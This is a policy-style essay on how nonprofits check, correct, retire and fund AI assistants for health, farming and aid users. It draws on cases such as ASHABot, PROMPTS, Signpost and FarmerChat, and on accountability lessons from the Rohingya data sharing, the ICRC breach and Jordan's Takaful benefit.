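Checkers need enough time to reply before the user has to act. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compares ASHABot with CataractBot, an assistant for eye-surgery patients in India. Doctors review all of CataractBot's answers, and the patient's own doctor replies if the knowledge base has no answer. Replies can be slow with both assistants. CataractBot tells patients to expect delays, and most of them can wait, but a health worker using ASHABot in a patient's home often can't.

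Even well-organised checking takes a lot of work to keep up. For Shiksha Copilot, which helps Indian teachers plan lessons, teachers had to review about 800 lesson plans for each of six grades in every state. They must repeat this whenever the curriculum changes, and one of the project's experts doubted that this could last. ASHABot has since grown to about 5,000 health workers. If they each asked as many questions as the original 20 users did, and ASHABot failed to answer the same share, over 600 questions a day would go unanswered. At ten minutes each, answering them would be full-time work for about 13 nurses. The real workload is probably smaller, since some health workers later stopped using the assistant, but it is still far too much for volunteers.

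Pay probably helps, although the evidence doesn't isolate its effect. Noora's trainers and the nurses at PROMPTS earn a salary, but they also have set hours, and answering messages is their main job. Paying the Rajasthan midwives a small fee per answer would not have given them more time at the clinic. Ramjee and colleagues suggest daily limits on requests, which would be easy to introduce. They also suggest motivating midwives by comparing them with their peers, which seems risky when so many were already afraid of being judged.

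Protection from blame should start with making "I don't know" an acceptable reply. A midwife could press a button that passes the question to a doctor, without her name appearing in any report her managers see. The organisation would still need to tell her privately if an answer was dangerous, and stop using her answers if this kept happening. Court translators who use a tool that Varuvel Dennison and colleagues call LegalTranslateAI are fully responsible for the final text, but they also do most of the work themselves and can change every word. It would be unfair to hold a midwife to the same standard for a one-line reply written between patients.

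Above all, people checking a model's answers need to know more than the model about the particular point being checked. Noora's trainers could see that a message contained a medical question without knowing more medicine than GPT-4o. Checking doses and diagnoses takes more expertise, and the level needed is rising, since the best models already outscored local doctors and nurses in the Rwandan test. Local people still often know more about language and circumstances. Experts noticed that VetBot, an Indian assistant for livestock owners, gave treatments for goats when farmers asked about lambs, because the Tamil words are similar. An organisation could send doubtful doses to a doctor, and ask midwives to interpret garbled recordings or say whether the nearest clinic has the drug.

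## Who can change what the assistant says

A midwife who spots a wrong answer usually can't change the assistant herself. She has to tell whoever controls the faulty part, and that may be an organisation she has never dealt with. Varuvel Dennison and colleagues studied eight AI services for health, farming, education and law. In six of them, a nonprofit ran the service on the ground and a technology company handled the software. Only FarmerChat and PROMPTS had enough technical staff to do both. Health experts received ASHABot's conversations by email every day and asked the developers to fix the errors they found.

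### From one reply to the whole service

The table lists the possible changes, starting with the one that affects the fewest people. The times are rough estimates for a small organisation that already knows what is wrong.

| Change | Who controls it | What it needs | Time | Errors it can fix | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the user again | Deploying organisation | A nurse or adviser, and a phone number | Minutes to days | Any, but for one person | Privacy, if someone else picks up the phone |
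| Edit the knowledge base | Deploying organisation, sometimes with a ministry | A subject expert | Hours, or weeks if a ministry must agree | Wrong, missing or outdated facts | Other answers that use the same page |
| Change the model's instructions | Deploying organisation or its technical partner | Some technical skill, and retesting | Hours to days | Tone, missing warnings, a few misread words | Answers to unrelated questions |
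| Add a guardrail | Deploying organisation or its technical partner | An engineer, and native speakers to test it | Days to weeks | Errors that a written rule can describe | Sound answers that it blocks |
| Replace the speech or translation software | Technical partner, from what suppliers offer | An engineer, recordings and native speakers | Weeks to months | Misheard or mistranslated questions | Languages that worked before |
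| Switch or retrain the model | Deploying organisation or partner for a switch; model developer for most retraining | Testing for a switch; specialists and data for retraining | Weeks for a switch; months or more for retraining | Weak grasp of a language, poor reasoning | Anything that staff tested on the old model |
| Shut the service down | Deploying organisation, funder, ministry or supplier | A decision, and money to tell users | Minutes | All of them | Access to advice |

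Answering one user again is strictly a remedy, not a correction, because the assistant can still give the next person the same wrong answer.

### A wrong dose in an approved manual

If a government manual gives a child's dose of a syrup as 10 ml when it should be 1 ml, an assistant that finds the right page and copies the dose will give a health worker the wrong dose. In ASHABot's pilot test, inconsistent doses in approved documents caused errors of this general kind.

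A nurse should phone the health worker immediately. If the system records which passages it used for each answer, staff can also find everyone else who was given the dose in an answer, but not people who heard it second-hand.

Editing the knowledge base is the natural way to correct an error. This worked well when ASHABot couldn't answer questions about a new payment from the Indian state of Rajasthan for families with a baby girl. Experts noticed the gap in the logs and in users' feedback, then added the policy without needing an engineer to change the model.

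A wrong dose is harder to fix than a missing policy, because the charity would have to contradict the government's own manual. Health workers may carry the printed version, and some will trust it over the assistant. A charity also may not be free to use a better source. In Andhra Pradesh, where the state government opposes chemical farming, FarmerChat searches only the state's documents, not its general knowledge base. The safest course is to block the page at once, have the assistant refer questions about the syrup to a nurse, and ask the ministry to confirm the right dose. Staff also need to search for other documents and translations that repeat the mistake.

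An engineer could instead add an instruction never to recommend more than 1 ml. This might work within hours, but the instruction would contradict the manual page, and the model might follow either. Instructions also accumulate. Signpost AI's *A Non-Technical Explainer* describes an early version of the International Rescue Committee's chatbot, which sent the language model 166 rules along with each question and the relevant passages. One rule was to answer only if the answer was in the knowledge base. That rule is good protection against invented facts, but it would also make the model more likely to repeat the 10 ml dose.

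A guardrail would probably miss the error too. Signpost's software checked the model's reply against another 58 rules and rewrote or removed anything that broke them. The published examples cover violence, self-harm, respect for other cultures and invented sources. In *What is Tech4Dev?* (2026), the online safety group Tattle describes six checks it is building for charities' chatbots. They look for slurs, toxic language, personal details, assumptions about gender, off-topic questions and irrelevant answers. All of these checks are useful, but a polite, relevant answer that gave ten times the right dose would pass them. It would pass even a guardrail that compared it with its source, because the source is wrong.

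A guardrail with a separate table of maximum doses would catch a dose that is too high. Somebody would have to compile the table from a different source and keep it up to date, which might be worthwhile for the 20 or 30 most dangerous drugs. But each added check can also wrongly rewrite sound answers. If each of 58 checks did this to one sound answer in 1,000, and no two rewrote the same answer, together they would rewrite nearly 6% of sound answers.

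Better speech recognition or translation would make the wrong dose easier to understand but wouldn't correct it. A new model might flag 10 ml as implausible, but that isn't a reliable safeguard, particularly if its instructions tell it to follow the manual. Retraining can also make an error harder to correct. If the charity had trained its model on the manual, the model might still give the old dose after staff had corrected the page.

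Shutting down the whole service would protect children from this dose but leave women without answers about bleeding. It makes sense only if staff suspect that many other pages are wrong and can't tell which. Otherwise they can stop the assistant from answering questions about doses and leave the rest running.

### Keeping the documents right

Correcting one page is quick if someone is already responsible for the documents. The teams in AIEP, the Gates Foundation's farm advice initiative, found that maintaining the documents took continuous work. Most teams used between a few dozen and more than 100 sources, such as manuals from research institutes and government agencies. According to Collis and colleagues, no central list showed what material existed, so the teams had to find it through partners. They often needed formal agreements to use private material. Qualified staff had to check that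 even freely available documents were correct, current and relevant to local farms.

Vota (2025), in *4 Lessons Learned From Global Digital Health AI Chatbot Failures*, discusses four health chatbot pilots in Peru, Kenya and Nigeria, all of which needed clinical experts to help choose the source material. The Agency Fund's *Agency Fund Accelerator*, an account of a support programme for eight nonprofits, reports that the quality of Noora Health's drafted answers depended heavily on the quality of its knowledge base. Noora's nurses review the drafts before sending them, so they have a chance to notice a bad page in the knowledge base.

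The work of reviewing documents is easy to underestimate. A farm service with 100 documents of 50 pages each has 5,000 pages, and an agronomist who spent three minutes on each page would need 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. Signpost had almost 30,000 articles. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take one person about 2,500 hours, which is more than a year's work. Many articles would go out of date before the review was finished, because offices move and asylum rules change.

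Staff therefore need to decide what to review first. Pages with doses, legal deadlines and phone numbers can do the most harm when they are wrong, so they should come before general advice on soil. Giving each of these pages an expiry date would also help. The assistant would stop using an expired page until someone had checked it. Users would get more "I don't know" replies when the reviewers fell behind, but these are safer than an outdated deadline and would show managers that the reviewers need help.

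Sharing the work would save a lot of effort, because the AIEP teams often repeated what others had already done. The GAIA project, run by the agricultural organisations CGIAR and CABI with Digital Green, is working on this. One agronomist's correction or mistake could reach every assistant that uses a shared collection, which is a reason to record changes and let each service reject them.

Some services could avoid much of the problem by using prewritten answers instead of generated ones. One of the pilots Vota describes gave young adults in Kenya information on sexual health through a fixed tree of questions and replies. Such a chatbot can't answer unexpected questions, but whoever corrects a reply knows exactly what the next user will read.

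### A model that misunderstands Kinyarwanda

The second error comes from the model, not the documents. A Rwandan clinic's assistant runs on a small model that often misses the negative prefix on Kinyarwanda verbs. When a mother writes that her newborn isn't feeding, the assistant responds as if the baby is feeding and reassures her.

Correcting the documents doesn't help here, because every page is already accurate. New instructions may help with a few words but are unlikely to teach the model grammar. Farmers in Tamil Nadu used local words for "fever" and other terms that VetBot, the livestock assistant, didn't recognise. Its developers added these words to the instructions until there were too many to manage, then asked farmers to write in standard Tamil. This made the developers' job easier but shifted the work to farmers, some of whom may not know standard Tamil well.

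FarmerChat had more success with a glossary. Bhojpuri speakers in Bihar often use their own words, so the software replaces those words with their Hindi equivalents before it processes the question. This was much easier than training a Bhojpuri model, but it relies on Bhojpuri being close to Hindi, which the models handle well. A glossary would not fix a misunderstanding of Kinyarwanda verbs.

A guardrail could send every message about a newborn to a nurse. That would protect babies while the clinic looked for a better solution, provided the software could recognise these messages and the nurse had time to reply.

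The clinic could also work around the model by translating questions into English and the answers back into Kinyarwanda. Shiksha Copilot, the Indian lesson-planning service, similarly had GPT-4 write lessons in English and an Indian model, Sarvam 2B, translate them into Kannada. GPT-4 wrote good lessons but struggled in Kannada, while Sarvam wrote fluent Kannada but weaker lessons. In the Rwandan test described earlier, linguists rarely needed to edit GPT-4o's translations. A good translator might therefore preserve the negative that the small model misses, although translation would add another step where errors can occur.

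Switching to a better model is probably the best solution for Kinyarwanda, since four of the five models in that test did nearly as well in Kinyarwanda as in English. For other languages, there may be no better model available. In Ethiopia, FarmerChat's staff found that models supported Amharic to some extent but most did not support Oromo at all.

Someone then has to train a model, as Jacaranda Health did for languages that available models handled badly, including Hausa and Xhosa. It paid for people to label training data. One developer said that waiting a year for GPT models to improve could have left hundreds of thousands of mothers without answers. According to The Agency Fund, Jacaranda also retrained speech software for a telephone service in Swahili and the Kenyan dialect Sheng, cutting the share of words it got wrong from 89% to 15%.

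These projects take an unusual amount of data and labour. ReadAI, the researchers' name for an Indian service that tests children's reading, had to train its own speech recogniser because existing ones were built for adults. It collected about 2,500 hours of recordings from 180,000 children. Digital Green and its partners had validated only 76 of their 275 hours of Gikuyu recordings when they reported their results. Charities also struggle to hire people who can do this work because they can't match large technology firms' salaries.

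### Telling the developer about a weak language

A small charity could report the Kinyarwanda problem to the model's developer, but it can't make the developer fix it. Retraining a large model for one clinic would make no commercial sense, and a future version might improve Kinyarwanda or make it worse for reasons unrelated to the report. Staff at Jacaranda, Noora Health, Digital Green and five other organisations presumably find it easier to get a hearing than a district clinic does, because OpenAI helped to launch the programme that supported them.

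A shared public test may be more persuasive than individual reports. If 50 organisations each complain about a few bad answers, a developer has to work out what the complaints have in common. A test with 500 Kinyarwanda questions and expert answers would show the size of the problem and whether the next model was better. Collis and colleagues argue that better tests would give developers a reason to improve their models for small farmers.

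Publishing a test can ruin it, because a developer may train a model on the questions. The model would then score well without understanding the language any better. AIEP withheld its 114 questions and answers for this reason. A reasonable compromise is to publish half of the questions so that developers can see what goes wrong, and keep the other half private to check whether they have fixed it.

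### When the developer retires a model

Developers also change models without being asked. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves, so it retires old ones to make room for new ones. Users generally get a more capable model, but an organisation that has tested its assistant in 11 languages has to test it again.

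The amount of warning before a model is retired varies. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives customers at least six months for most models, three months for specialised versions and possibly just two weeks for previews. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. Both companies say they email customers who are using a model, but if a technical platform holds the account, a charity depends on that platform to pass the warning on. Anthropic also tells customers who use its models through cloud platforms to check the dates themselves, because some platforms set their own.

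Even a single model's shutdown date can be hard to establish. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer reported that one Google page gave no date and another gave 20 October 2026.

After the retirement date, requests to an Anthropic or OpenAI model fail. Google often redirects requests for its retired models to newer ones. On 8 October 2026, it announced that it was sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, eight weeks after releasing 3.7 Flash. On 18 September, Google had said that it was not retiring its Gemini 2.5 models and would keep them available until further notice. By 2 November it had changed that plan, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements. Since 1 December, requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

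Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of the three models in Mozilla.ai's asylum test. A helpline that chose it because of the results might now be sending refugees answers from a model the test did not include.

Redirecting requests to another model keeps a service running, which matters to a woman who texts about bleeding on the day of the change. But a redirect can go unnoticed for months, whereas a failed request is obvious. Staff can reduce this risk by recording which model produced each answer, if the provider reports it, and setting an alert for any change. They should also check for new models on a fixed day each month, because not every warning will reach them.

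Retirements also affect the automated checks. One guardrail in the asylum test used a version of GPT-5-nano that OpenAI will shut down on 11 December 2026. An organisation that had measured how many bad Farsi answers this guardrail caught would have to repeat the measurement with the replacement. At the $12,000 estimated earlier for a service in 16 languages, three model changes a year would cost $36,000, not including the cost of fixing any errors.

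Both Anthropic and OpenAI leave this testing to their customers. That is fair to a software company with its own engineers but less realistic for a small charity. The Agency Fund reports that many nonprofits lack the capacity to keep track of changes in AI tools. A small test may also be inconclusive. When agronomists graded several models' answers for AIEP, they rated them all highly, and the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

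The surrounding software can disappear too. OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* confirms that the company closed its Assistants API, which many chatbots relied on, on 26 August 2026. OpenAI had given a year's notice. WOZTELL's *How to Migrate Your AI Chatbot* warned customers of a chat platform that the upgrade was not automatic and that they would have to rebuild their chatbots. An organisation that rebuilds a chatbot by hand can easily leave out an instruction added after a dangerous answer. It could check whether past errors had come back by keeping a list of them and putting the same questions to every new version.

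Shared software can do some of this work. Project Tech4Dev's *Welcome to Kaapi* describes open-source software that lets nonprofits connect to several developers' models in the same way, compare different set-ups and add guardrails. This should make switching models much easier. The nonprofit still has to supply the Kinyarwanda questions and someone who can grade the answers.

### Hosted and downloadable models

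An organisation that downloads a model and runs its own copy can keep using it after the developer retires it. The model stays the same until the organisation changes it, and a local group with the right skills can train it on Kinyarwanda without asking the developer. Messages can also stay on the organisation's computers. PROMPTS runs on an adapted copy of Gemma, so this can work on a large scale.

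Hosted models are becoming harder to adapt. OpenAI has let customers train some of its models on their own examples, but it closed this service to new customers in May 2026. Existing customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027, although models they have already trained will work until OpenAI retires the underlying versions. Digital Green trains OpenAI models further for FarmerChat. Unless it has a separate arrangement, it will soon have to make corrections through its documents and instructions, or move to another model.

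The downloadable models a charity can afford to run are often the weakest in its users' languages. *Multilinguality at the Edge* (Miranda, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 232 papers on small and multilingual models. Phones typically have 6 to 12 gigabytes of memory, and a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) needs more than 8 at a common level of precision. Engineers can compress the model to fit, but several studies found that this worsened performance in languages other than English. Training a small model on an additional language can also make it worse at those it already handles, so an organisation that adds Kinyarwanda to a Swahili model should test its Swahili again.

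Running a larger downloadable model on a rented server avoids the memory limit but costs more and needs an engineer on call. The organisation also takes on work that a hosted provider would do, such as installing security updates and fixing crashes at night.

For most small organisations, a hosted model that works well in the users' language seems the better choice, with the documents, instructions and test questions stored somewhere the organisation controls. It changes these most often and can take them to another provider. A downloadable model makes more sense when no hosted model handles the language, messages are too sensitive to send abroad, or connections are poor. But small models did so badly in the Hausa health test that a charity in that position might do better to offer approved recordings until it can train a safer model.

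### When the grant ends

Collis and colleagues warn that the cost of attracting users must remain affordable after the initial funding runs out. The same applies to the cost of checking answers. Kenyan counties cover only about a tenth of the cost of PROMPTS. If donors withdrew and the counties paid no more than now, the service could keep about one mother in ten at the current standard, or keep more by spending less on each. The salaries of nurses and document reviewers would be an obvious cut, because the software would keep answering without them.

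When a message seems urgent, PROMPTS holds it for a nurse instead of sending an automated reply. If the nurses left and nobody changed this rule, the women in the most danger would get no answer. Before the last nurse leaves, someone has to either close the service or replace the queue with an immediate message telling the woman to go to the nearest hospital.

How long an abandoned assistant keeps running depends partly on its model. If somebody keeps paying the bill, an assistant that uses an OpenAI or Anthropic model will fail when the company retires that model. One that uses a Google model may be switched automatically to a newer model that nobody has tested for the service. A model downloaded to a clinic's computer could still be giving 2026 dosage advice in 2030.

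Funders could prevent much of this by paying for an assistant's closure in advance. Collis and colleagues suggest tying some grant payments for shared digital tools to how many organisations adopt them. This would discourage projects that nobody uses, but for an assistant it would reward growth rather than upkeep. A grant for an assistant should also set aside money for a few months of monitoring after the project ends, and name the person who will switch it off.

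The deploying organisation is best placed to tell users, because it has their phone numbers. Texting all 3 million mothers registered with PROMPTS would cost $30,000, assuming one US cent per text. The organisation could afford this during a grant, but perhaps not afterwards. A telephone service can play a recorded announcement to callers. An app is less reliable, since many people won't open it until they need help. PROMPTS carries the county government's name, so the county should agree to the wording and say where mothers can ask questions instead.

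## How outsiders find failures and what remedy users can get

Most of the people who check an assistant work for the deploying organisation or see only what it shows them. If they miss a failure, or can't get anyone to fix it, human rights researchers, journalists or a security firm may expose it. The best-documented examples come from older aid technology: a register of refugees, a database of people looking for lost relatives and a formula for ranking poor families. None involved an AI assistant, but outsiders or the organisations themselves recorded what happened to the people affected, which is rare.

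### Three failures and who found them

In June 2018 the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and the government of Bangladesh began registering Rohingya refugees who had fled Myanmar. Refugees who registered received a Smart Card, which they needed to get food and health care. Between 2018 and 2021, Bangladesh sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with thumbprints and other details, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return. Researchers interviewed 24 refugees for Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021), and 23 of them said UNHCR staff had not asked them about sharing data with Myanmar. One man learned from his receipt that someone had ticked "yes" to sharing his data without asking him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read.

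UNHCR denied doing anything wrong. According to Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group*, the agency said that it had asked refugees separately for this consent, and that those who refused could still get the same services. It accepted that a fuller explanation might have helped in some cases. Twenty-four interviews can't show how many refugees misunderstood. But a ticked box would not record whether a refugee felt able to refuse. The one man who remembered the question said he felt unable to, because he needed the card.

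Of the 24 refugees, 21 later learned that Myanmar had cleared them for return, and all 21 hid in other camps. Bangladesh had not forced anyone back by the time Human Rights Watch published its report. Twelve of the 21 were added to the lists in 2019, when the lists drew on UNHCR's registration, so their cases have the clearest link to UNHCR.

Some refugees saw the danger before the investigators did and protested against the registration in late 2018. In *The UN's refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, Rahman recalls warning in 2017 that the data could help force people to return. UNHCR had therefore heard the objection years before the investigation, which added evidence and publicity.

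On 9 November 2021, hackers used an unpatched flaw to break into servers of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The servers held data on people separated from their families by war, migration or disaster. A security firm working for the ICRC noticed an anomaly after new detection software was installed, and the ICRC confirmed the intrusion on 18 January 2022, 70 days after it began.

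The break-in affected more than 515,000 people. In an open letter, *ICRC cyber-attack*, the ICRC's director-general, Mardini, expressed deep regret and described phone calls, letters and visits to remote communities to warn them. *Towards safer digital services* (ICRC, 2023) reports that staff explained the likely risks and what they had done to reduce them. By the ICRC's own assessment, its response was a marked success. For a time, staff had to use simple spreadsheets to search for missing people.

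Jordan's government launched a cash benefit called Takaful in May 2019 with help from World Bank loans. It can't afford to pay every eligible family, so its National Aid Fund ranks them with a formula that uses 57 indicators of income and wealth. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023), which draws on 70 interviews, found that the formula could penalize families for things that did not make them better off. An old car lowered a family's chances even if they needed it to fetch water. A Jordanian woman with a foreign husband and children usually counted as a household of one. Ten applicants said they had changed their figures because the online form rejected people who spent more than they earned. The Fund said it allowed expenses about 20% above income.

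More than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places in the first half of 2022, so at least 280,000 would have missed out under any formula. A better formula would have changed only which households missed out. Human Rights Watch would prefer to replace the ranking with benefits for everyone at certain stages of life, such as childhood and old age, so part of its criticism is about the limited budget.

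| | Rohingya data | Red Cross break-in | Takaful in Jordan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found it | Refugees objected; Human Rights Watch gathered the evidence | A security firm working for the ICRC | Applicants complained; Human Rights Watch gathered the evidence |
| How long it had run | About three years before publication | 70 days | About four years before publication |
| Who could correct it | UNHCR and Bangladesh could stop sending data, but not recall it | The ICRC could secure its servers, but not recover the copies | The National Aid Fund |
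| What those harmed received | No remedy in Human Rights Watch's account | A warning, an explanation and an expression of regret | A right to appeal, sometimes without reasons for the result |

The ICRC found its problem fastest because it had installed software to look for such problems. No software could have detected that a refugee felt unable to say no. Interviews revealed this, but they took seven months in Bangladesh and about a year and a half in Jordan. All three cases are known because someone published them, so they are weak evidence of how long a typical failure lasts.

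### What carries over to assistants

The lessons about data apply almost directly to AI assistants, whose logs are also databases of vulnerable people. A log may record a pregnancy, a violent husband or an asylum claim in the person's own words, and nobody can recall it once someone has copied it. Even ordinary corrections can be difficult. For *Equipping communities for accountability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Maubert, Kemp and Haykowska interviewed 12 aid and civil society practitioners in early 2026 on behalf of CLEAR Global, a nonprofit that works on language barriers. They report that local staff often could not correct or delete someone's data because a partner or a technology company held it.

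The ICRC's warnings are also a good model for telling users about wrong answers. If 2,000 farmers had received the same wrong urea rate, calling each of them for five minutes would take 167 hours, or about four weeks for one person. But the organisation can call them only if it has kept their phone numbers, and stored numbers can be stolen. It could delete the numbers once a warning would no longer help, perhaps after the harvest.

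The Jordanian case is less similar to the farmers' situation. A rejected family gets a message that it is "not among the poorest", so it knows what happened, whereas a farmer given a wrong fertiliser rate gets no such message and may blame the rain. The Fund can also reverse its decision, which is no longer possible once a crop has died. Researchers could also find rejected families through two Facebook groups about the benefit, but farmers who don't know that they share a problem have no reason to start a group.

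Assistants are easier to test from outside, though. The Fund refused to publish its full list of indicators or their weights, so Human Rights Watch had to piece the formula together from interviews and official replies. Anyone with a public assistant's phone number can ask it 200 questions and have a nurse check the answers. This would reveal bad answers, but not who acted on them. The organisation might not be able to reproduce an answer if it has changed the model since, so testers should record the date and the exact wording.

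The difference between advice and decisions will shrink as assistants start to help with benefit forms. If an assistant wrongly tells a family that they don't qualify for a benefit, they may never apply. The family would then have no rejection to appeal and would not appear in any count of people refused.

### Accountability towards donors

Aid agencies often present chatbots as a way to be more accountable to the people they serve. Madianou (2021) argues in *Nonhuman humanitarianism* that chatbots reduce participation to a "box-ticking exercise". For example, a chatbot might ask a woman to rate her food parcel from 1 to 5. The agency could include her rating in a report, but she couldn't use it to ask why the agency had left her sister off the list of recipients.

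Part of Madianou's evidence is an earlier study of the recovery from Typhoon Haiyan, which hit the Philippines in 2013. Agencies had opened text-message hotlines so that survivors could hold them to account, but the agencies mainly used the messages in reports that justified their funding. They could use an assistant's log in the same way, for example by impressing a funder with a count of eight million answers even if nobody had checked them.

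Some of Madianou's criticism of chatbots is out of date. Most of those she studied followed scripts or picked out keywords, and she found that they fell short of claims about their intelligence. Current assistants can hold a conversation and respond to complaints that don't fit a standard form, but the agency still decides whether anyone reads those complaints. Madianou's 45 interviews were with groups such as aid workers, donors and developers. She doesn't list aid recipients among them, and they might have valued even a limited chatbot more than she expected.

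*Ungovernable or Humanitarian Experimentation* (Sandvik and Lidén, 2023) describes the use of generative AI in aid as experimentation, because agencies are using it in emergencies where the results are hard to predict or control. Experimenting can be justified, since agencies can't learn whether an assistant helps without trying it. But a chatbot pilot may have none of the protections of a medical trial, where an ethics committee normally reviews the plan, patients can refuse without losing their usual care, and someone can stop the trial early.

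A pilot can reveal problems before a chatbot is widely used. UNHCR developed a chatbot with Facebook to handle some of the many calls to its office in Jordan, but withdrew it after a pilot in 2017 and 2018 uncovered legal, data protection and other problems. Smaller pilots may miss such problems. According to Madianou, a company reportedly tried out a therapy chatbot called Karim on 60 Syrians in Lebanon, mostly men and boys, when more than a million Syrian refugees lived there. A test that small, with so few women, could easily miss a serious problem for them.

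Agencies answer to donors first because donors, unlike aid recipients, can withdraw funding. Bryant (2020) argues in *ReliefWatch*, a report for the think tank ODI, that this gives agencies little reason to hand any power to recipients. Maubert and colleagues add that charities competing for grants may fear losing money if they admit to a digital failure. Donors who want honest error reports therefore have to make it safe for charities to send them.

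### Whether to deploy without full safeguards

Organisations often promise that a person will review what their AI produces. Vinck and Pham (2026) argue in *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* that this is a real safeguard only if reviewers have the authority to intervene, understand both the system's limits and the local context, and can access records of its inputs and outputs. The people affected must also have an accessible way to appeal. Vinck and Pham conclude that agencies should mostly not use a system that can't have effective safeguards.

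Their conditions help explain why some human checks work better than others. Noora Health's nurses can change a drafted reply before a patient sees it, whereas ASHABot's midwives saw none of the answers the assistant gave on its own.

The condition about appeals fits decisions better than advice. If a computer refuses someone cash, an official can overturn the refusal. For advice, the nearest equivalent is probably a right to have a person check an answer before the user needs to act on it. Few services could currently offer this for every question, so a strict reading of Vinck and Pham would rule out many assistants that now answer people directly.

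Withholding a useful service also does harm. Jeannie Annan, who leads research and innovation at the International Rescue Committee, makes this case in *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why* (*Fortune*, 2026). She notes that aid has shrunk by 25% since 2024, while almost 260 million people need it. Clinics and schools are closing, so many people would have nobody to help them without an assistant. She also accepts that people in crisis have the least power to refuse a technology or contest its errors, and says they should never be used as test cases.

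In practice, Annan is closer to Vinck and Pham than her title suggests. During her agency's Signpost pilot, the share of the assistant's answers that passed its checks rose from 52% to 77%. Because nearly a quarter still failed, staff continued to review every answer and kept the most sensitive questions away from the model. As a leader, Annan has an obvious stake in the programme, but her attention to the failure rate suggests that she isn't only promoting it.

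The real disagreement concerns services that can't afford to review every answer. Let *b* be the average benefit of a good answer and *h* the average harm of a bad one, both compared with no answer at all. If 77% of answers are good, releasing the assistant without review does more good than harm when

0.77*b* > 0.23*h*

or when a bad answer does less than about 3.3 times as much harm as a good answer does good. At the original 52%, the limit is about 1.1 times. These limits are probably too strict for Signpost, because an answer could fail its checks for poor tone without misleading anyone.

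Questions about bus routes would easily pass this test. Questions about a child's medicine might not, since a right answer may save a trip to the clinic but a wrong one could kill the child. It therefore makes sense for an agency to decide topic by topic. It could let the assistant answer alone on topics where mistakes do little harm and assign its few reviewers to the rest.

The formula leaves out effects such as lost trust. Spencer (2024) warns in *Humanitarian AI revisited* that badly deployed chatbots can reduce people's trust in the institutions behind them, which might later stop someone from taking good advice. The formula also sets one person's gain against another person's loss. This is easier to defend if the person who loses receives something in return, so a service that wants to release imperfect answers has a stronger duty to offer a remedy.

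### Appeals and compensation

Jordan's experience suggests that a right to appeal is of little use without enough staff to handle appeals. The National Aid Fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022. Its call centre had 13 operators for almost 30,000 calls a month. Each operator had about 105 calls per working day, or less than five minutes per call. One man travelled about 90 minutes to appeal in person, found dozens of people ahead of him and went home.

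The Fund told Human Rights Watch that it responded to 98% of grievances. But when a widow whose children lacked Jordanian citizenship appealed online, the Fund confirmed its decision without saying why. In a 2020 survey of applicants, 75% did not know they could complain about the registration process.

Complaints did change one important rule. Until 2021, a family's rank also determined how much money it received. The Fund dropped that rule after people complained that the amounts were arbitrary and confusing. They could see that two similar families received different sums, which is much easier to notice than a wrong answer from an assistant.

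The outcome of an appeal also has to reach everyone who has used the original result. Maubert and colleagues heard of a case in Ukraine in which people who were refused international aid automatically became ineligible for national support. They could not appeal or get their details removed from the international database. An assistant that passes information to a benefits office could create the same problem, so the organisation running it should be able to trace and correct every copy of that information.

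The remedy for bad advice should fit the loss. An agency whose assistant gave an asylum seeker the wrong deadline could pay for a lawyer and write to the court to explain the mistake. If an assistant gave a farmer the wrong urea rate, its operator could replace the seed or pay a fixed sum. If one in 10,000 of FarmerChat's 1.6 million farmers lost $100 this way, paying all 160 would cost $16,000, plus the cost of handling the claims.

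The organisation would not be able to tell from the log whether a farmer followed the advice or whether the advice killed the crop. Investigating each field could cost more than compensating the farmer. It would be simpler to pay anyone who received a dangerous answer and reports a plausible loss, and accept a few false claims. The organisation should also contact everyone who received a dangerous answer without waiting for them to complain, because most of them won't know they have a claim.

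### Conditions set by donors

Donors can set conditions that users have no power to demand. After the Rohingya investigation, Human Rights Watch urged donors to insist on independently supervised data protection assessments before a project starts and annual audits afterwards. Donors that fund an AI assistant could similarly require an outside test in each of its languages and a small budget for compensation.

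Donors have attached conditions to aid before. By 2019, Canada and Sweden required charities they funded to show where affected people took part in decisions, according to Bryant. The UK had tied some of its funding for UN agencies to a measure of their accountability to affected people. These examples predate the recent cuts, and donors with less to give may be less willing to pay for oversight.

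Someone also has to check that written conditions are met. UNHCR's own policy required a data protection assessment before it shared the Rohingya data, but staff said they had done only several smaller risk assessments. A former senior official told Human Rights Watch that the agency generally did not carry out full assessments. A donor who had asked to see the completed assessment in 2018 would have learned this before Bangladesh sent most of the names.

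Some lenders have their own complaint bodies. People who believe a World Bank project has harmed them can complain to the Bank's Inspection Panel, which investigates whether the Bank broke its own policies. The panel reports to the Bank's board and can't award compensation. It might help a group of families who objected to a formula like Takaful's, but it would be a very slow way to deal with one wrong answer from an assistant.

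### An independent complaints service

ReliefWatch was designed to give aid recipients a complaint channel that no aid agency controlled. Its designers developed the idea in northern Iraq in 2019, with more than 100 aid recipients and 22 staff from humanitarian organisations. A survey there had found that 64% of people who had made a suggestion or complaint received no response.

People could contact ReliefWatch through a chatbot on Facebook Messenger or WhatsApp, or speak to local coordinators at interviews and community meetings. ReliefWatch would publish their comments without names, on a map that showed the general area. Agencies could reply, and a public marker would show how responsive each one was. The most attentive would earn a "Top Listener" badge.

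An earlier plan would have let people rate the aid itself. The designers dropped it after aid staff objected that agencies doing difficult work in dangerous places would score worse than those with easier jobs. The objection seems fair, but without those ratings, an agency could improve its score on the marker by replying politely and changing nothing. A survey question about whether people were satisfied with the replies would catch some of this.

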